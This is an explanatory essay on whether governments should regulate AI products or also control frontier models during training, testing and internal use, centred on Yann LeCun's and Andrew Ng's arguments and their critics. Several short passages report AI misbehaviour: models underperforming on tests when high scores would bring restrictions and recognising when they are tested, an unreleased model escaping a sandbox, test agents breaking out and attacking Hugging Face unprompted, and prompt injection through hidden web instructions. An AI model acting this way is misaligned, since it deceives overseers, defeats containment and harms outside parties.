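# Regulating AI Products and Controlling Future Advanced AI Systems

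## What is the difference between regulating AI products and controlling future AI systems?

AI regulation consists of the laws and official rules that govern how companies build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns products, such as software that reads X-rays for hospitals or screens job applicants for employers. Regulators check whether the software does its job safely and fairly. A newer group of rules covers the most capable AI systems while developers are still training and testing them, before there is a product to buy. Supporters of these rules worry that a future system might become so capable that people could no longer correct it or switch it off.

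Policymakers disagree about whether they need both to regulate AI products and to control future AI systems. The computer scientist Yann LeCun wants governments to regulate products but not research. Much of the disagreement is about when danger first appears during an AI system's development, which depends on how companies build it.

Older AI programs mostly did one job each. The systems now in dispute are general-purpose, so the same system can draft a contract, write software or answer a medical question. A model is the trained AI system itself, before anyone builds it into a product for users. An application is a model put to a particular use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, gives GPT-5 as an example of a model. OpenAI, which developed GPT-5, made the product ChatGPT by combining several models with a chat window,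 content filters and access to the web.

### From training to use

To build an AI model, the developer and its contractors first collect text, images and other material from across the internet, filter it and put it into usable form. The developer then pre-trains the model, which takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. During pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to reduce its mistakes. In post-training, the developer refines the model, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs the developer wants and penalises the others. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies do it. Those that train the most capable models are called frontier developers.

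Things can already go wrong during training. The data may include copyrighted work that the developer had no licence to use, or knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. The training objective captures only part of what the developer wants, and the finished model may have abilities that nobody planned. The model may also act during training. Developers let models run code inside a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped from one. A law could require developers to register before they start, assess the risks of a training run in advance, or produce a safety case, which is a structured argument from evidence about the risks of going ahead. OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that developers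 should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

Testing overlaps with training, since developers alternate between the two until the model performs as they want. Their own staff, and sometimes outside evaluators, measure what the model can do, including whether it could help a novice make a weapon. The tests are imperfect, partly because models have become better at recognising when they are being tested. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual after researchers told them that a high score would bring restrictions. Testing can also be hazardous, because measuring a dangerous ability may mean letting the model use it. Legislators could require developers to run particular tests. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a rule that developers must check for dangerous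 capabilities by a fixed protocol. The European Union's AI Act, which passed in 2024, already requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

Developers then use many of their models inside the company, before or without releasing them. This is called internal use or internal deployment. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, distinguish it from development because the system is already performing tasks and producing value. Dario Amodei, the head of the developer Anthropic, has said that AI writes about 90% of his company's code. According to Kwon and Casper, frontier developers often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. Developers may also let a model do things that no customer's version can, such as change experimental code or start new training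 runs.

An employee could cause harm with such a system, deliberately or through a careless instruction, and the system could also evade the company's controls. Outsiders might not learn of either, because there are no customers to complain and no independent researchers studying the system. Proposals for this stage therefore rely heavily on disclosure. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that developers report these models' capabilities, how staff use them, what safeguards they have and who oversees them. 2025 laws in California and New York require large frontier developers to send officials confidential quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

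A developer can release a model by keeping it on computers it controls and letting customers use it over the internet, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. Either way, some people will try to use the model to commit fraud or break into computers. A developer that hosts its model can cut off abusive customers or withdraw the model, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded, and those people can remove the safeguards more easily. A law could require developers to publish a safety report or obtain a licence before release. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early proposal for governing such models, recommended using risk assessments to decide whether a model should be released freely, released with extra safeguards or withheld.

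Often a different company builds the application. It might, for example, train the model further on radiological images and add an interface and filters. The main danger is that a model that performs well in general performs badly at the specific task, or that the adaptation makes it worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warm or empathetic. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Testing the original model could not have revealed this effect of the adjustment. A regulator can require tests of the application for its stated purpose and refuse approval if it fails them.

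Once the application is in use, more parties share responsibility for it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) proposes security duties for developers, for the services that host and run models, for the organisations that offer them to the public, and for users. A user may ask for malicious code. Someone else may hide instructions in a web page to make an AI agent, a system that takes actions with little supervision, act against its own user. The system may also make a mistake, and an agent's mistake can do damage before anyone can step in. At this stage the law can require companies to monitor their systems, report serious incidents, withdraw faulty systems and compensate the people they injure.

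### Where the rules attach

Product regulation and pre-release rules differ in when their duties begin. Product rules apply when a company sells an AI system, offers it or puts it into use, and their requirements depend on that use. Pre-release rules apply to a developer during training, testing or internal use, before any product exists. Pre-release rules are not necessarily stricter, since one might only require registration, while a product rule can ban a system.

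Kwon and Casper find that even recent rules for frontier AI follow the habits of product law. Legislators have assumed that development ends before deployment begins, that danger comes from use by outsiders, and that duties start when a product enters the market. Some other hazardous industries are regulated differently. In the United States, drug companies must give the Food and Drug Administration their trial protocols and results before and during testing, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors on site at nuclear facilities.

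Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons to start early with frontier AI as well. Dangerous abilities can arise unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model after its release, and models can spread quickly. If they are right, a rule that takes effect only at the point of sale comes late. But early rules also have drawbacks. Kwon and Casper, who write about gaps in oversight, warn that a badly drawn boundary could burden legitimate research and discourage useful work.

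The line between the two kinds of rule is unclear in places. The EU's AI Act covers a system that a company puts into service "for own use", and Kwon and Casper interpret this phrase to include internal use, though their interpretation is untested. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal deployment, similarly argues that "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release in most of the legal texts it covers.

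Conditions on release share features with both product regulation and control of future systems. They apply when a model is about to enter the market, but they may depend on its general capabilities rather than any particular use. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets conditions on both release and development. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches the "Critical" level must have safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) arranges the company's precautions by stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misbehaviour at scale after release.

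Both product law and pre-release rules can work before harm or after it. In product law, approval and compulsory testing require a company to satisfy an official or meet a standard before it goes ahead. Liability and recall work afterwards. Under product liability, a maker must pay for harm caused by a defect in its product, and the prospect of paying gives it a reason to take care from the start. In a recall, the maker takes back or repairs what it has already sold. Under pre-release rules, a developer would write a safety case before a training run continues, but it files an incident report after something has gone wrong in the laboratory. New York allows 72 hours for such reports and California 15 days, and both cut the time to 24 hours where people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

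Remedies after the event work best when an injured person can identify a product, a fault and a company. General-purpose AI makes all three harder to identify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes legal liability for many AI harms as unclear, and when several AI agents act together, investigators may struggle to establish when and how a failure occurred. Compensation is also a poor remedy when the harm exceeds what the company could pay.

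### Three contrasts that debate often merges

Public debate tends to merge three separate distinctions. The first, between products and research, is about what the developer is doing with the system. The second, between present and future harm, is about when the harm occurs, which affects how much evidence there can be. The third, between misuse and loss of control, is about whether a person is directing the harm. People who merge these distinctions associate products with present harm from misuse, and research with a possible future loss of control.

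Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, stop or contain an AI system. The term is also used more loosely. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect such events from public information, quotes a policy practitioner who called it "poorly defined to date", and notes that a chatbot that gets around one guardrail would technically count. The strict meaning is the useful one for policy, since that chatbot's operator can still switch it off. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, loss of control means that regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Its experts found, on evidence from before December 2025, that the systems they examined lacked the abilities needed to cause such a loss of control. They also reported that specialists disagree deeply about the future, with some considering such scenarios implausible and others thinking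 they could end in human extinction.

People can lose control of AI because a system undermines those overseeing it (active loss of control) or because they hand over so many decisions that they cannot take them back (passive loss of control). Misuse is a person's deliberate use of AI to do harm, but it can overlap with loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes the possibility that people lose control because someone deliberately releases a highly autonomous system.

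A current model can do harm before release. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, models being tested at OpenAI, including an internal one, broke out of their isolation and attacked the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. The harm came out of research, and nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face.

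A future system can also be a product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, listed GPT-5 as OpenAI's entry among leading language systems; GPT-6 Astra had not yet been released. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by 11 September customers were using Astra so heavily that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Product regulation can apply to a system like that on the day it goes on sale, however advanced it is, but only pre-release rules can apply while it is being trained.

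| Stage | Pre-release rules | Product regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Registration, risk assessment, safety case | None |
| Testing | Compulsory evaluations, outside scrutiny | None until a company seeks approval for a product |
| Internal use | Disclosure to officials, incident reports | Only where the law counts a company's own use |
| Release | Final checks on what the model can do | Duties begin; approval where the law requires it |
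| Building into applications | None for the application itself | Tests for the intended purpose |
| Use | None for the product in use | Monitoring, incident reports, recall, liability |

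## Who argues for regulating products but not research, and what exactly do they claim?

Yann LeCun, a French computer scientist, is the best-known advocate of regulating AI products but not research. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio are deeply concerned about the risks, but LeCun told Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

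LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta when he set out his position in 2023, and Meta was then building its AI strategy on openly published models. He left at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which raised €1 billion in a single day, according to *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (Kitson, 2026). He is now the company's executive chairman and a professor at New York University (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, *Learning Abstractions*). AMI Labs is developing an alternative to large language models (LLMs), the type of system behind ChatGPT and its rivals, so LeCun has a commercial interest in the claim that LLMs are a poor route to human-level AI. At Meta, he had a commercial interest in the freedom to publish models. But his views on openness were not simply his employer's, since talk of restricting publications helped drive him out of Meta, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*.

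Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, agreed "almost entirely" with LeCun that governments should not regulate the technology itself. Ng made one exception, for research on recombinant DNA. He thought scientists were right to adopt containment rules at the Asilomar conference in 1975, because a new pathogen could escape and no government could switch it off. He saw no realistic risk of AI escaping, and pointed out that governments could make companies shut down their servers. His objection to regulating AI research therefore depends on a factual judgement about AI, and he would presumably change his mind if that judgement proved wrong.

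The AI researcher François Chollet said that regulation might be needed for reckless deployment of potentially harmful applications and for monopolistic behaviour by some LLM providers (quoted in Willison, 2023). He compared limits on the size of models to limits on the number of transistors in electronics.

### LeCun's statements from 2023 to 2026

In April 2023, LeCun and Ng discussed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, LeCun said, "I'm all for regulating products that get in the hands of people." He saw no point in regulating research and development because he thought this would only reduce the knowledge that could make the technology safer. Governments already intervene when drugs, aircraft or cars endanger the public, and he accepted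 that they should also do so when AI products do.

An audience member asked what would make a pause a good idea. LeCun imagined a company that deploys a system on a small scale and finds it does real harm. The company should stop deploying that product, he said, but this would be no reason to ban AI research. The first cars had poor brakes and no seat belts, and the roads had no traffic signals. People added these gradually, and eventually an agency made sure the products were safe.

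LeCun also said that OpenAI's work on GPT-4 was product development, not research, because OpenAI had become a for-profit company that no longer revealed how its products worked. This classification is awkward for his argument because the letter asked developers to pause the training of GPT-4's successors, which by his description was largely product development too. He called stopping product development "a question" and returned to the subject of regulating what reaches the public.

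Yann LeCun made his best-known comparison in this debate in June 2023. He told the BBC that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, TechSpot reported. Neither technology existed when the question was asked. Turbojets eventually became "incredibly reliable and safe", he said, according to Geo News' *What makes Meta scientist Yann LeCun so sure AI is absolutely safe?*, and AI would follow the same course. In another version of the comparison, set in 1920, he conceded that getting safety slightly wrong might hurt some people, as cars and aircraft had, but said it would not wipe out humanity.

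With this comparison, LeCun claims that engineers need a design before they can make it safe, and predicts that they will then succeed. But he also called AI safety "a complicated engineering problem that we haven't even begun to solve" in an interview for TIME's *Yann LeCun*. TIME's editors added that thousands of passengers had died during the trial and error that made aviation safe.

LeCun also told the BBC that people could always switch off the data centre running an advanced system. Digital Trends reported him as saying that if developers found a design unsafe, they could simply decide not to build it. Someone would have to make that judgement before there was a product, so if research stays unregulated, it would be made by someone who works for the developer.

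LeCun sounded friendlier to regulation when he appeared before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on 19 September 2023. In his written *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), he welcomed work with regulators on transparency requirements, safety mitigations and standards for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. He called the White House's voluntary commitments on AI, which Meta had joined, "a critical step", and accepted that some models should stay closed. He did not separate products from research in the testimony or ask Congress to leave research alone. He was appearing as a Meta executive and often wrote "we", which may explain the difference in tone.

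A month later he told the *Financial Times* that "regulating research and development in AI is incredibly counterproductive," as quoted in PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn*. He accused leading AI companies of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve established firms. According to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*, he attributed this to a "superiority complex", their belief that only they could develop AI safely.

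In a July 2025 conversation with Nicholas Thompson of *The Atlantic*, published in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), LeCun said that a future AI system was about as likely to do something dangerous as the next jetliner was to blow up. Thompson objected that aviation is one of the most regulated industries in the world, while AI has hardly any rules. LeCun replied that the two were "pretty much the same", because AI for medical diagnosis or driver assistance already goes through careful testing and needs official authorisation. He said chatbots had no such rules because the risk of major harm from them was small. In other words, he thinks the amount of regulation a system faces should depend on its application.

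By June 2026 LeCun was arguing mainly about access. The United States had blocked foreigners from using Fable and Mythos 5, two of Anthropic's models, and at the VivaTech trade fair in Paris he compared this to banning the printing press. Kitson quotes him as saying, "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no." LeCun also accused companies like Anthropic of lobbying to make open-source AI illegal. According to French Tech Journal, he answered predictions of a security disaster by saying that email brought spam and scams, and people fixed those too. In a keynote at the UN Open Source Week, which Belshaw (2026) reproduced in *On the importance of Open Source AI*, he said that people had greatly overstated the dangers of cyberattacks and AI-assisted bioweapons.

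The American measure limited who could use two finished models and did not regulate research. LeCun supports regulating products, but he evidently opposes letting governments withhold a general-purpose model from large groups of people on security grounds.

In October 2026, Yann LeCun told Forlini that that summer's break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was "totally preventable" and blamed badly designed sandboxes. In Seoul on 12 October, he rejected calls from Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman to moderate the pace of AI development. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that he called AI taking over the world science fiction and said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI was safer than building jets.

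LeCun's attack on Amodei the following month was more personal. "Dario's spiel since GPT-2 has always been about hyping the dangers," he wrote on X, claiming that Amodei wanted open models banned so that he could stay in control. Anthropic insists that it never sought a ban, according to *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026).

GPT-2 offers LeCun some support. In February 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei was then a research vice-president, withheld the full model because it might flood the internet with false news. According to 凤凰网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026), Cornell researchers later rated the credibility of the model's text out of ten, and the full version scored 6.91 while a half-sized version, already public, scored 6.72. Withholding the largest version had therefore achieved little by then. The result is not evidence of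 Amodei's motives or of the risks of models released seven years later.

### The five premises

LeCun's case for regulating products and leaving research free rests on five premises.

1. Harm comes from use. LeCun told Ng that harm is very difficult to identify before it occurs. A company should therefore try a product on a small scale, watch for harm and correct it.

2. Present systems are too limited to escape human control. LLMs "fool us into thinking they are smart", he said in a lecture covered by Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). In his view they mostly store knowledge and repeat it, and they understand little of the physical world. He makes exceptions for coding and mathematics, where a computer can check whether a new result is correct.

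3. Capability will grow gradually. LeCun told Thompson that human-level AI would come through a series of innovations, starting with systems about as intelligent as a rat or a cat. Engineers would have time to learn how to make each one safe.

4. Engineers will design safety in as they build. He finds it very unlikely that people could be clever enough to build a superintelligent system and yet unable to give it good objectives. He also argues that humans seek dominance because they are a social species, and that a machine would have no such drive unless its designers put it there.

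5. Rules on research entrench large firms and harm open models. In 2023 he called control of AI by a few companies the most dangerous outcome, according to The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*. He expects AI assistants to supply most of people's information, and he does not want a handful of American and Chinese companies to choose their biases.

The case for regulating products requires only that some harm comes from use, because product rules would then have something to prevent. Few people on either side would deny that premise.

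The case for leaving research unregulated is harder to make, because it depends on little serious harm arising before release. The limits of present systems support it, since a weak model can do less damage if it gets out of a laboratory. The fear that regulation would entrench large firms also supports it, but that is a drawback to weigh against the benefits of regulation. It would not justify ignoring a grave danger, and it is a weaker objection to a rule that binds only the few largest developers.

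LeCun's conclusion that rules for superhuman systems can wait depends on both today's systems being limited and progress being gradual. Even if today's models are quite harmless, waiting would be a mistake if the next generation were far more capable. His method of correcting harm after a small trial also assumes that the harm stays small enough for people to recover and improve the design. He states this assumption only in the version of the turbojet comparison where mistakes hurt some people but do not wipe out humanity. His argument depends heavily on it, and his critics direct much of their criticism at it.

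LeCun's defence of open models is hard to reconcile with the first premise. If harm comes from use, a developer has good reason to keep control over who uses its model. In the 2023 Senate testimony to which LeCun was responding on X, Amodei warned that a company gives up that control once it publishes the weights. LeCun answers that critics exaggerate the dangers and that open systems are safer because more people examine them. The second claim fits ordinary software well, since finding a flaw there usually leads to a repair, but it applies less well to deliberate misuse of a model that works as intended.

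### How he would build safety in

LeCun's confidence in future systems comes largely from a design he has promoted for several years, in which a system plans towards a set objective and must respect built-in limits. He contrasts it with LLMs, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. An LLM gets its objective from the user's prompt, which LeCun considers "a very weak specification" because the model's response depends on its training. Developers can train a model further to refuse dangerous requests, but users can still find prompts that get round the training. According to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (2026), LeCun conceded in Seoul that it is hard to constrain a model's behaviour fully through such further training alone.

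In his alternative, the system first builds a representation of its current situation, then uses a "world model" to predict how a possible action would change it. It can repeat this for a whole sequence of actions, score the predicted results against its objective, and check them against guardrails, which are conditions that no plan may break. It searches for a sequence that achieves the objective within the guardrails, and only then acts. Mathematicians call this constrained optimisation. A household robot told to clear a table, for example, might compare several ways of carrying a knife and reject any in which the blade passes close to a person.

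The world model is the hard part. LeCun told Thompson that he had worked for almost 20 years on getting machines to understand the physical world by predicting what happens next in a video. Predicting every detail does not work because too many details, such as the face of each person in an audience, are unpredictable. His Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA, first converts the video into an abstract summary that leaves out much of this detail, then makes predictions about the summary. JEPA is the core of a larger architecture he presented in 2022, whose six modules are a configurator, perception, a world model, a cost module, an actor and short-term memory.

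LeCun regards prediction as a condition of safety. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) quotes him asking in Seoul how, without prediction, anyone could be sure that a system would act safely. This approach has a real advantage, because a planning system would compare each proposed action with an explicit rule and reject those that broke it, whereas an LLM's training only makes unsafe outputs less likely.

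LeCun describes such a system as "safe by construction", but its design ensures at most that it obeys its guardrails as far as it can foresee the results. The system may approve a plan that breaks a guardrail in practice if its world model predicts wrongly, and no guardrail will rule out a danger that the designers failed to anticipate. LeCun accepts the second point. He told Thompson that how to design objectives and guardrails that prevent dangerous behaviour is "not a solved problem", though he does not think it infeasible. No one has shown that world models can predict and plan reliably in complicated real settings.

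LeCun is also describing a system that the leading companies are not building. He thinks LLMs are safe enough because they are limited, and that their successors will be safe because engineers will design them differently. This leaves out the possibility that LLMs, or agents based on them, become much more capable while remaining as hard to constrain as he says they are. He considers that unlikely because he sees no path from LLMs to human-level intelligence. But if he is wrong, the difficulty he describes in controlling LLMs becomes a reason for concern, and his proposed design offers no protection unless developers switch to it.

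### How consistent is he?

LeCun's main argument has not changed. He told Ng in 2023 that there was no intrinsic qualitative difference between AI and earlier technologies, and Angelo (2026) quotes him saying much the same three years later. He has opposed restrictions on research and open models both at Meta and since leaving it. His Senate testimony differs in emphasis but does not contradict this, since a government can require transparency and red-teaming for products. However, it could also require them during training, and he did not tell the senators which he meant.

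LeCun has been less consistent about where research ends. A rule that paused or inspected a secret commercial training run would regulate product development under the definition he used in April 2023, but research under the definition he seems to use elsewhere. The present dispute centres on such runs. He wants to protect research because it spreads knowledge and helps others make AI safer. Those reasons apply most clearly to published work and only weakly to a company that keeps its methods secret, which LeCun has criticised OpenAI for doing.

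His factual claims have also shifted as AI has improved. In 2023 he said AI systems "can't really plan at all", but by 2026 he granted that they could invent new things in code and mathematics. He still holds that AI can improve itself in hardly any other field. But AI systems are software, and AI already writes most of the code at companies such as Anthropic, so coding is an important exception for anyone who expects progress to stay gradual.

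In April 2023 LeCun expected machines to match human intelligence in the next few decades. By July 2025 he thought it might happen within ten years, though he warned that it is almost always harder than people think. He had told Ng that it was premature to discuss how to make such systems safe until somebody had a blueprint with at least a chance of reaching human intelligence. AMI Labs is now working from a blueprint that he believes has that chance.

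## Is safety a property of the application or of the model?

LeCun's premise that harm comes from use implies that legislators should regulate what people do with AI and not the technology itself. Andrew Ng has defended this rule in detail, mainly by comparing AI to electric motors.

In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Ng called the alternating-current motor a technology, meaning a tool with many possible uses, and called a blender or an electric car that contains the motor an application. Regulators can work out what might go wrong with a blender and require a safer design, but examining the motor would teach them little about the blender's safety. Ng returned to the example in *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024) to argue against SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of large AI models potentially liable for some very large harms.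 He added that the same motor could go into a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If the law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, they would shut down or make motors too small for most purposes. That might prevent some bombs, but the public would also lose blenders and dialysis machines.

Ng told the senators that a model still under test in a company's data centre is "essentially a piece of math", not yet an application. He also compared models to motors to criticise laws that single out models by how much computation was used to train them. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, he argued, but either could power a laboratory that makes biological weapons. He would base the rules on the nature of the application and the number of people it reaches, so that a chatbot with 100 million users faced stricter requirements than a research project with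 100 users. Reach is a sensible measure for disinformation, which does more harm as more people see it, but it works badly for weapons because one user may be enough to cause the harm.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more general case for this position in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They argued that whether an output is harmful usually depends on context that the model cannot access. They allowed a few exceptions, including sexual images of children, which are harmful in any context. They were writing mainly about misuse, and said their argument applied less strongly to accidents and other failures.

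### Phishing emails

A phishing email tricks its reader into opening a malicious link or attachment. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, the email may only describe an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click. The harmful part is on the linked page, which the model has no access to. A developer could stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails. The same is true of much disinformation. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research that found true but misleading posts had done 50 times as much as false ones to increase vaccine hesitancy. A propagandist could use even a model that writes only true statements to summarise real news, then add the misleading context afterwards.

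They therefore want most defences to be downstream of the model, where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses work whether a person or a machine wrote the message. They also see one advantage in closed models. A company that hosts a model can review an account's whole history, which might contain hundreds of requests, and compare it with a known attack. That is much easier than judging each request as it arrives.

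Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) supports their point about account histories, since the company found and disrupted hackers who had been using its Claude models. But the paper also describes a Russian espionage group that used AI to prepare web addresses, send phishing emails and watch for victims. A model running the whole operation has far more context than one writing a single email, so it has a better chance of recognising the attack. The group's AI agents also rebuilt its malicious software whenever security products detected it, making those downstream defences less effective.

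### Help with biological weapons

Step-by-step help with a mass-casualty weapon is a harder case for the view that safety depends on context. Ng told the senators that ChatGPT can suggest how to win an Olympic medal, but winning one is still very hard. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argued that information on pathogens was already on the internet, and that the hard parts were obtaining materials, doing the laboratory work and spreading the result. Because most of a would-be attacker's questions would be about ordinary biology, they wrote, a model would have to refuse to help with any bioengineering to be sure of never helping a terrorist.

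Their argument assumes that AI adds little to what people can already find online. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only ordinary online resources, while the others could also use leading mid-2025 language models with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

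In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without it, which was not a significant difference. The models did help people get further through the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In one task, the original analysis implied that 56 of the 77 people with AI had begun the practical work with the right materials. The reanalysis found that only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. The models had often given bad advice on a part of the task that required no manual skill. Models from 2026 no longer made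 several of these mistakes, so the trial is weak evidence that current models would help novices as little as the models in the trial did.

Ng recommended estimating such risks by listing the steps to a catastrophe, estimating the probability of each and multiplying them. This is useful, but a general model may help with several steps at once. If it doubled the chance of success at each of four steps, overall success would be 16 times as likely. In 2025, Hong and colleagues estimated only a 1.3-fold gain for the core sequence as a whole, which showed no sign of such compounding. Ng also expected an early warning, because drug companies would be producing many cheap new cures before terrorists could make advanced weapons. But that warning might come too late, because new cures have to pass clinical trials and terrorists don't need approval for their weapons.

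The case for regulating dangerous capabilities is that they can make a model dangerous regardless of the product it is sold as. A model that could guide an untrained person through making a pathogen would be dangerous whether a company sold it as a tutor, a search engine or a programming assistant. A law that classified these products by purpose might not treat any of them as high-risk, because none is a weapon. Anthropic followed this reasoning when it released Claude Opus 4, adding safeguards against certain weapons development tasks as a precaution because the model had performed better on the company's tests.

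Context still matters in biology. Anthropic stressed that vaccine research can look much like weapons work, according to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company banned accounts linked to research whose aims it was unsure of. Some of those scientists may have had no harmful purpose.

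Narayanan and Kapoor's treatment of intimate images suggests how to handle this uncertainty. A model cannot verify whether the person in a requested image has consented, but they favor refusing all such requests because refusing legitimate ones does little harm. By the same reasoning, a developer should weigh the harm of refusing honest users against the harm of helping a dishonest one. Refusing to write emails would be absurd, but refusing the few requests most specific to a biological weapon would inconvenience some scientists, while answering the wrong person could contribute to a great many deaths. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes reducing the burden on honest users by giving sensitive answers only to people whose identity the provider has verified.

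### Where the motor comparison breaks down

Critics object that a general-purpose model has no single intended use for a regulator to assess. Jérémie Harris told a Canadian parliamentary committee that nobody could count the applications of a system like ChatGPT, and that regulating them one at a time would be a losing game of "whac-a-mole", according to openparliament.ca. He applied this objection only to the more extreme risks.

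A motor, like an AI model, has no single use, and Ng would answer that legislators need to deal only with the harmful uses. In TIME in August 2024, he praised a Senate bill against non-consensual deepfake pornography and official guidance on fake product reviews. Such measures can work when the damage is limited and the authorities can find the culprit. But Anderljung and colleagues point out that criminals and hostile governments are much harder to regulate than companies in sectors such as health care.

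The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus preferred a comparison with explosives, which also have many legitimate uses. In *The misguided backlash against California's SB-1047*, he noted that governments still regulate how companies make explosives and who they sell them to. Both comparisons can fit the same model. Motors are a better comparison for most of what a model does, but explosives are better if it can give substantial help with a weapon.

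A firm that builds on someone else's model may also be unable to inspect or repair it, whereas a blender maker can test a motor and return a faulty one. A company that rents access to a closed model cannot examine its weights and usually has to wait for the developer to correct a flaw. Even the developer may not know everything the model can do. Anderljung and colleagues describe a user who found, years after the release of OpenAI's GPT-3, that an odd string of letters made it malfunction. A model can also become more capable after release if someone trains it further, connects it to other software or asks it to reason step by step.

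Defenders of application rules can reply that the firm knows its customers and can test the finished product, filter its outputs or choose another supplier. They can add that if users keep discovering new abilities after release, the developer's tests will miss some of them too. Both points are fair, but neither helps the firm correct a fault inside the model. Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to the "least cost avoider" principle, which places a duty on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. They apply it to companies that host models, which they say should monitor and report misuse. For a defect in the model itself, the principle would often place the duty on the developer.

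Agents create a further difficulty because they choose their own actions and may take harmful ones that nobody requested, whereas a motor does nothing until someone builds it into a machine. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, observed that a faulty brake line hardly concerns the public until the car is on the road, but an advanced AI system could cause harm while its developers were still testing it. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 has since shown that this can happen.

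Arguably, an agent's safety still depends on its surroundings. The same agent is less dangerous without internet access, and LeCun blamed the Hugging Face attack on badly designed sandboxes. But how strong a sandbox must be depends on what the agent inside it can do, so developers have to measure the model's abilities anyway. Those measurements may be unreliable. Korzekwa describes simulated organisms that evolved to recognise a researcher's test environment and stopped replicating there, which hid the trait the researcher was trying to remove. AI models have also become better at recognising tests, so a law that relies on pre-release testing could give false reassurance.

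### The dispute over open weights

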